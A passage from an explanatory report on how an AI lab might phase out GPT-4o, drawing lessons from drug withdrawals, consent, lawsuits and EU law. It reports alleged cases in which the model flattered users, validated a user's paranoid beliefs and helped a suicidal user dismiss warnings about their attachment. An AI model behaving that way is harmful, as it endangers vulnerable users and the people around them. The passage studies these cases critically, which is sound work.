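| Mental health crisis | 3.0 | 4.4 |

This comparison removes lasting differences between patients, such as a long history of addiction, but not the effect of the man's drinking, because that began around the time of the taper.

The overdose results also varied with how the taper ended. Patients whose dose was back near its old level a year later had almost twice their earlier rate of overdoses, while those who had stopped completely had no clear increase. Lowering the dose and raising it again may be dangerous because the body loses its tolerance in between, or the patients in most trouble may have been the ones who couldn't finish the taper.

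Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study from British Columbia, found no link between tapering and overdose in patients without opioid addiction, but most of its patients took lower doses than Agnoli's. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found that, among people who had recently begun long-term use at a high dose, those who began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses. The largest of these studies, *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, covered nearly 200,000 people. It found a small increase in overdose or suicide after tapering and no significant difference after a sudden stop.

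The evidence suggests that a change is riskiest for people who have taken a high dose for a long time, and that doctors do better to act early. It does not establish that gradual reduction is safe, or even that it is always safer than stopping at once.

Patients may also need more help than they get. Chemist + Druggist's *Coroner warns of ‘lack’ of medicine withdrawal support services* reports that excessive use of codeine contributed to the death of Michael Barry, 46. The Essex coroner who investigated his death warned that more people could die because services to help patients come off such drugs safely were missing.

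### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a slow-release opioid pill. People who misused it often crushed it to get the whole dose at once, then snorted or injected it. In August 2010 its manufacturer replaced the pill with a version that was harder to crush. The drug stayed on sale, so little changed for patients who swallowed it as directed, but people who had been crushing it abruptly lost the immediate full dose they wanted.

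The new pill partly worked as intended. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* cites studies that found less snorting and injecting, and fewer poisonings and overdose deaths involving this type of drug. But heroin was available to people who could no longer misuse OxyContin. The review *Opioids and Chronic Pain* describes a study of American states that found heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common before 2010.

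Comparing states helps because a nationwide change, such as cheaper heroin, should affect them all. If heroin deaths rose more in states where more people had misused OxyContin, the new pill is a plausible cause. But states were also closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids with little medical supervision, and the states with the most misuse may have seen the most closures. Both changes cut off people who were already dependent, so it is hard to tell how many heroin deaths resulted from the new pill alone.

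Two differences probably explain why Britain avoided a similar shift after it withdrew co-proxamol. The usual replacements for co-proxamol were much less toxic, while heroin was more dangerous than the pills it replaced. Also, many people who misused OxyContin were addicted to opioids and sought another one, whereas most people who took co-proxamol wanted pain relief, and their doctor could prescribe a different painkiller.

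A lab that withdraws a model should consider what the model's most attached users will turn to instead. For GPT-4o, the alternatives included outside services and home-made imitations.

### Designing a phase-out for a model

Attachment to a chatbot differs from opioid dependence because a person who loses a model for a month and then gets it back has not lost a physical tolerance that protected them from overdose. Some lessons from drugs still apply because they depend only on how many people use the product and for how long. Labs can only guess whether lessons that depend on how people react to losing the product also apply.

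| Design choice | Evidence from drugs | Does it carry over to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Close it to new users first | Co-proxamol prescriptions fell by more than half within months, though doctors were also switching existing patients | Yes, since the group can then only shrink |
| Set a fixed end date | Prescriptions dropped again when the licences ended, while the exception with no end date still continues | Yes, especially if users leave slowly |
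| Watch what people use instead | Little shift after co-proxamol, a probable shift to heroin after OxyContin | Yes, but the size of the shift will differ |
| Give months of notice | People went on dying during Britain's phase-out, and nobody measured what patients gained from it | The cost does, the benefit is unknown |
| Lower the limits gradually | Faster opioid cuts went with more crises, but studies conflict | Only a guess |
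| Support people during the change | Doctors received a list of alternatives, but nobody tested its effect separately | Only a guess, though a low-risk one |

A lab should first close the model to new users, because this takes nothing away from anyone who already relies on it. The lab can do this as soon as it suspects a hazard, before deciding whether to withdraw the model, and can reopen access if the suspicion proves wrong. British health officials use the same rule when a medicine runs short. During a shortage of the painkiller co-codamol in 2026, North Central London ICB's *Medicines Supply Notification* advised doctors to start no new patients on it and to avoid stopping anyone abruptly.

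The right length of notice depends on how dangerous the model is. In the earlier example with invented numbers, moving 100,000 people to a newer model prevented 200 serious harms a year, while the removal caused 100. Each month of notice delays the move and so allows about 17 serious harms. If notice and good support reduced the harms caused by removal to 60, they would prevent 40, enough to justify a little over two months of notice. GPT-4o's 15 days of notice would have allowed about eight serious harms. If the model were half as dangerous, the same benefit would justify almost five months.

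Most of the benefit of notice probably comes early, when people save their conversations, try other models and tell someone they are upset. A lab that wants to give more notice should say what users can do with the extra time. Britain's phase-out called for each patient to have a medication review with a doctor who had a list of alternatives. A lab could similarly ask users what they do with the old model, then help them set up a newer one for the same tasks.

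A falling usage limit, like the one Character.AI used for teenagers, gives the heaviest users time to fill the hours they lose. But they may spend the final weeks dreading each reduction. Unless the danger is severe, a lab could find out which effect is stronger by giving half of its users a falling limit and the other half full access until the same end date, then comparing how the two groups are doing a month later.

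The lab should also avoid repeatedly withdrawing and restoring a model. The opioid patients who did worst were those whose doses had returned to about the old level. The physical explanation for this doesn't apply to chatbots, but each time the model returns, attached users have a reason to wait for the next return instead of moving on.

A lab has to start watching for substitutes before the end date, while it can still change course. It could test the services that users mention most often and ask a sample of the remaining users each week what else they have tried. If many are moving to something worse, the lab can improve its own replacement or close the API routes that outside services depend on. Slowing the phase-out would help only if the extra time made people less likely to switch to a worse product.

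## Can users accept the risk themselves, and what does the law require of the lab?

A phase-out takes a product away from some adults who would gladly keep it at their own risk. They could ask the lab to explain the danger and let them decide after signing a waiver. This would respect their choice, but their consent can't cover harm to other people, and a waiver protects a lab from lawsuits less than one might expect.

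### The argument from autonomy

Adults are allowed to climb mountains, drink heavily and marry people their friends distrust. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain adults to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. One of his reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does.

Suppose a 58-year-old widow has talked to GPT-4o most evenings for a year. She sleeps well, sees her daughter every week, and has tried two newer models and found them dull. The lab knows that the model harms some of its users, but she has a year of her own experience with it. If she reads the evidence and decides that the model is worth the risk, the lab needs a better reason to overrule her than the rate of harm among other users. The lab may also be thinking of its own costs and lawsuits, which would make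 it a poor judge of what is good for her.

This is a strong argument that she should be free to use the model, but a weaker one that OpenAI has a duty to supply it. A mountain guide may refuse to lead a dangerous route even if the client accepts the risk, and the client can look for another guide. OpenAI may also refuse, but it should consider her reasons carefully because it controls all lawful access to GPT-4o.

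### Can people consent if the product affects their judgement?

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in autumn 2025. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026), he had been relieved to get GPT-4o back that August. Later that month he read about the death of Adam Raine and told ChatGPT that Raine's chats resembled his own. ChatGPT replied that this kind of intimacy could go wrong but that its relationship with him was different, and added, "I'm aware of the danger."

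Gordon's mother is suing OpenAI, and no court has tested her account yet. If the transcripts are accurate, he had the warning that a consent form would have given him, and the product helped him dismiss it, which a climber's rope can't do.

Supporters of letting users consent can reply that most users are not in Gordon's position. English law, for example, presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision isn't enough to prove otherwise. If a lab treated every request for GPT-4o as a symptom of impaired judgment, no user who asked for the model could consent to its risks.

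Advance consent could help with the cases in between. Some psychiatric patients write down, while they are well, how they want doctors to treat them in a crisis. A user could similarly agree that the lab should move them to another model if they stop sleeping or start talking about suicide, even if they object at the time. They could also name a friend for the lab to contact.

However, this works best for people who sign before they become attached, and a lab that has closed a withdrawn model to new users has none left. A cooling-off period would partly solve this. The lab could ask existing users to spend two weeks on another model before deciding whether to sign. Someone who still wants GPT-4o after two weeks away has made a more considered choice than someone who signs in a panic on the last evening. But two weeks may not be enough to weaken a year's attachment, and the break could be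 dangerous for someone who relies on the model to get through the night, so the lab would have to offer support during it.

### Can a lab describe the risk?

A doctor can tell a patient that natalizumab kills roughly one in 1,000 people who take it, but no lab can give a similar figure for GPT-4o. The studies so far have compared how often models give dangerous replies and haven't measured how many users come to harm. The danger also depends on what the user will say later. The widow may be safe now but at risk next winter, when her daughter moves abroad.

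People consent to unknown risks when, for instance, they volunteer for the first trial of a new drug. The researchers must admit what they don't know, watch for harm and tell the volunteers what they find. A lab could similarly tell users, "In conversations about suicide, this model gave dangerous answers more often than its successor. We don't know how many people it has hurt." It would then have to collect the missing data and ask people to decide again when the evidence changed.

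Consent should also apply to only one dated version of the model, because someone who agreed to use the November 2024 version has not agreed to a more flattering one released in March. Gordon's mother complains that OpenAI didn't tell users what it had changed in GPT-4o or when.

### Children and other people

The risk to children is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A lab can hardly check identity documents for hundreds of millions of users, but it could for the few thousand who apply to keep an old model. If 500 teenagers applied and the check caught 95% of them, 25 would get through. The lab could catch more of them by asking for a new photo every few months, since some teenagers will borrow a parent's account. The drawback is that adults would have to attach their legal names to very private conversations.

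Harm to third parties is a more serious problem, because nobody can consent on their behalf. Fortune (2025) reports a lawsuit over Soelberg, a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and himself. The suit alleges that he was already unstable when he encountered GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had instructed the model not to challenge false premises. In another case, reported by the Daily Journal, a woman is suing over a user who stalked her. She alleges that GPT-4o affirmed his belief that powerful enemies were watching him and scored him a "level 10 in sanity". Police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon.

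One reply is that alcohol also leads some people to hurt others, and most countries punish drunk drivers without banning alcohol. But bars are supposed to stop serving customers who are visibly drunk. A lab sees far more than a bartender does, so it has less excuse for continuing to serve someone who is planning violence.

The stalking case also shows how such a safeguard can fail. OpenAI's automatic system allegedly flagged the man's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and shut it down in August 2025. A member of the safety team allegedly restored it the next day and called the shutdown a mistake. Anyone who keeps access to a withdrawn model by consenting to its risks should therefore have to accept monitoring for threats to others. More than one person should review any decision to restore a flagged account.

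### What happened under the Right to Try Act?

The United States already lets some patients take unapproved drugs largely on the basis of their own consent. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with a life-threatening illness ask a company for a drug that has passed only the first stage of human trials. The patient must have exhausted approved treatments, be unable to join a trial and consent in writing. The FDA doesn't have to approve the request. The Act also protects the company and the doctor from most lawsuits, but not from those over misconduct such as gross negligence.

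Few people have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's yearly summaries list only about a dozen drugs that companies supplied under it in its first four and a half years. The agency's older compassionate-use route handles well over 1,000 requests a year, and the FDA allows about 99% of them, so the FDA had seldom been the obstacle. The Act lets companies refuse, and they often have reason to. A drug in trials may be scarce, insurers need not pay for it, and a bad outcome could harm the company's reputation.

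The Act is a weaker precedent for GPT-4o than its name suggests. It covers dying people with no approved treatment left, while GPT-4o's users can switch to other chatbots. Lawmakers wanted patients to decide for themselves, but they still excluded any drug that its maker had discontinued or whose trials the FDA had halted for safety. A withdrawn model would fail an equivalent rule.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

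Labs have no protection like the Act's. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI, many of them about GPT-4o.

Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) is a typical complaint. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025, a month before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. The complaint says she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months. Earlier versions urged her to seek help, but GPT-4o allegedly agreed with her that crisis lines could feel dangerous. She knew she was talking to a machine but still felt the connection was real.

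Her mother's main claims are that GPT-4o was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users about it. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The complaint also relies on a state law that stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

She wants compensation, punitive damages (extra money that punishes the defendant) and a court order. The order would require ChatGPT to end conversations about methods of self-harm and warn users about psychological dependency, and it would have an independent monitor audit OpenAI every quarter. She also wants OpenAI to delete models built from conversations with Alice and other vulnerable users. If a court agreed, it could forbid OpenAI from preserving GPT-4o, which is what campaigners want most. But OpenAI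 should keep the model until the cases end, because it is important evidence for both sides.

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to handle 12 such cases together. OpenAI supported the request, but Raine's father opposed it. The order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) left out a 13th case because the court had not received proper notice of it, and paused the others until a judge took charge of the whole group. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* confirms that the cases will proceed in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more suits on 14 October 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the group.

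On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. They cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and is willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

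Florida had been the first state to sue, in June. It is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. A thousand violations would cost up to $10 million, and a million up to $10 billion. Florida also wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI is trying to keep the case away from a state jury.

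Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October, after the first eight states had sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). At least 11 states have now sued. No court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o was defective.

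If a lab withdraws a model partly because it is dangerous but mentions only cost and low use in its announcement, a state could add that announcement to its list of examples of misleading statements.

### Why bringing a model back can make things worse

A company that sells a dangerous product may owe compensation even if it didn't know about the danger. If it knew and kept selling the product, a jury may also award punitive damages. In California, the plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a wilful and conscious disregard for people's safety. Plaintiffs therefore try to prove what the company knew and when. For example, Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death* that the Raine family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on discussing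 self-harm.

OpenAI learned a lot about GPT-4o in the months after it restored the model. The Raine family sued OpenAI later in August 2025. By the end of October, OpenAI had published its clinicians' comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5, and Altman had said GPT-4o was harming some users.

Alice Carrier died before all this, but police found Gordon's body on 2 November. His final long conversation with ChatGPT began on 8 October 2025 and ran to 289 pages. Futurism read all of it and found that ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline only once. OpenAI was already routing sensitive messages to a safer model by then, so either the router missed much of this conversation or the safer model also failed.

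His mother can argue that OpenAI had already taken this model away from him and then chose to give it back. To show that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, plaintiffs often point to a safer alternative, and she can point to GPT-5, which OpenAI was selling in the same menu. She must still prove that GPT-4o contributed to his death. OpenAI could reply that it removed the model in August to simplify ChatGPT, not because of a known danger, and that he might have had similar conversations with GPT-5. OpenAI told CBS News that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments, with help from clinicians.

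A lab might worry that withdrawing a model will look like an admission of fault. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety fix to prove negligence, so that companies aren't punished for making repairs. California's courts make an exception for product defect claims, so a jury there may hear about the withdrawal. But a lab that keeps a dangerous model running to avoid creating that evidence risks more injuries and internal emails that would be much more damaging in court.

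Reinstating a model isn't always reckless. A lab that brings one back for a limited group, with new safeguards and evidence that they work, has evidence of precautions to show a jury. OpenAI had little evidence of such precautions in August 2025.

The law also biases labs towards removal. The family of someone who dies while using a model can sue for millions, but a subscriber who loses a helpful model can usually hope for a refund of about $20. The family of someone who died after an abrupt removal might sue too, but they would struggle to prove that the lab had a duty to keep supplying the model. A lab's lawyers will therefore tend to recommend removal even when keeping the model for some users would do less harm. The lab should consider their advice on legal risk, but not treat it as an estimate of harm to users.

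### What can a waiver exclude?

A waiver is a promise not to sue. The rules vary by US state, so the table gives only the general position in California, where most of the private cases are.

| Claim against the lab | Would a signed waiver help? |
|---|---|
| It failed to warn the user | Yes, if the warning was clear and specific |
| The model's design was defective | Not much, since sellers generally can't sign away this liability for injuries |
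| It was careless | Sometimes, but not if the carelessness was extreme |
| It lied about safety or harmed someone on purpose | No |
| It broke consumer law, and the state is suing | No, because the state signed nothing |
| The user hurt someone else | No, because the victim signed nothing |

Even when a waiver covers only ordinary carelessness, courts look at how much choice the person had. In 1963 California's supreme court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital required patients to sign, partly because people who need treatment can't bargain over the terms. A lonely user who signs because it is the only way to keep a companion could make a similar argument. Children can usually cancel such agreements.

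A consent form may also hurt the lab, since it proves that the lab knew about the danger. That is acceptable if the lab also acted to reduce the danger. But if the form is the only safeguard, a plaintiff can show the jury a signed page describing how the victim might die, along with evidence that the lab did nothing else to prevent it. The form is mainly useful for informing users, so the lab should write it for them and not for its lawyers.

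### What European law adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding promises instead of issuing an order, much as the US government did with Fable 5.

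The Commission has less power over old models for now. Models that were on the European market before August 2025, as GPT-4o was, have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. If campaigners got GPT-4o back for good, those requirements would soon apply to it. It is uncertain whether the Commission would act over emotional reliance. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health but concerns dangers from the abilities of the most advanced models, and a two-year-old chatbot may not be one of them.

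The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to sue. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Four of its rules matter here:

- People can claim for medically recognised damage to their mental health, not just for physical injury.
- A company can't exclude its liability by contract, so a waiver has no effect on these claims.
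- When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider any recall or other safety measure, including one that the company took itself.
- If a case is too technical for the injured person to prove in full, the court may presume that the product was defective or caused the harm.

GPT-4o went on the market in 2024, so the older rules might still apply if OpenAI switched it back on unchanged. If OpenAI substantially retrained it first, a court could treat it as a new product under the newer rules. That would create a bad incentive, because a lab would face more liability for repairing an old model than for restoring it with its faults. A careful lab would still repair it, since the older rules don't excuse a known danger either.

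A third law, Directive 2019/770, covers contracts for digital services, including some where users provide personal data instead of paying. A company may change a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, the company must give reasonable notice, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days.

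Suppose a subscriber in Lisbon paid for a year of ChatGPT mainly to use GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed it, she could probably cancel and get a refund for the remaining months, but she could not make OpenAI keep the model. The August 2025 removal, which came without notice, looks harder to defend under this directive than the February 2026 one. A company can avoid the cancellation rule by letting her keep the old version at no extra cost, as with an existing-user clause, but only if that version still meets the required standard, which a dangerous model may not.

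### Does anyone have a right to notice or continuity?

No jurisdiction appears to give users a right to keep a chatbot. California and New York have passed laws on AI companions that require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to a machine. Neither law covers how a company should end the service, so users in both states have to rely on general consumer law and the contract, which the company wrote.

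European users have somewhat more protection. Besides the directive on digital services, an older EU law on unfair contract terms treats as suspect any term that lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds. A real danger to users would presumably count as serious grounds. A company would find that exception harder to claim if it said it was removing a companion because few people use it, so a lab with a safety reason has another incentive to state it.

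China has gone furthest in writing a rule for this situation. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. A provider that takes such a service offline would have to handle the shutdown properly, for instance by telling users in advance. The draft sets no minimum notice period and gives users no right to keep the service.

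A lab could promise more than any of these laws requires. It could guarantee 60 days' notice for ordinary retirements and less for dangerous models, and give users its reasons, a copy of their conversations and a refund. It should keep the right to suspend a model immediately in an emergency, because otherwise it might have to choose between breaking its contract and leaving people in danger.
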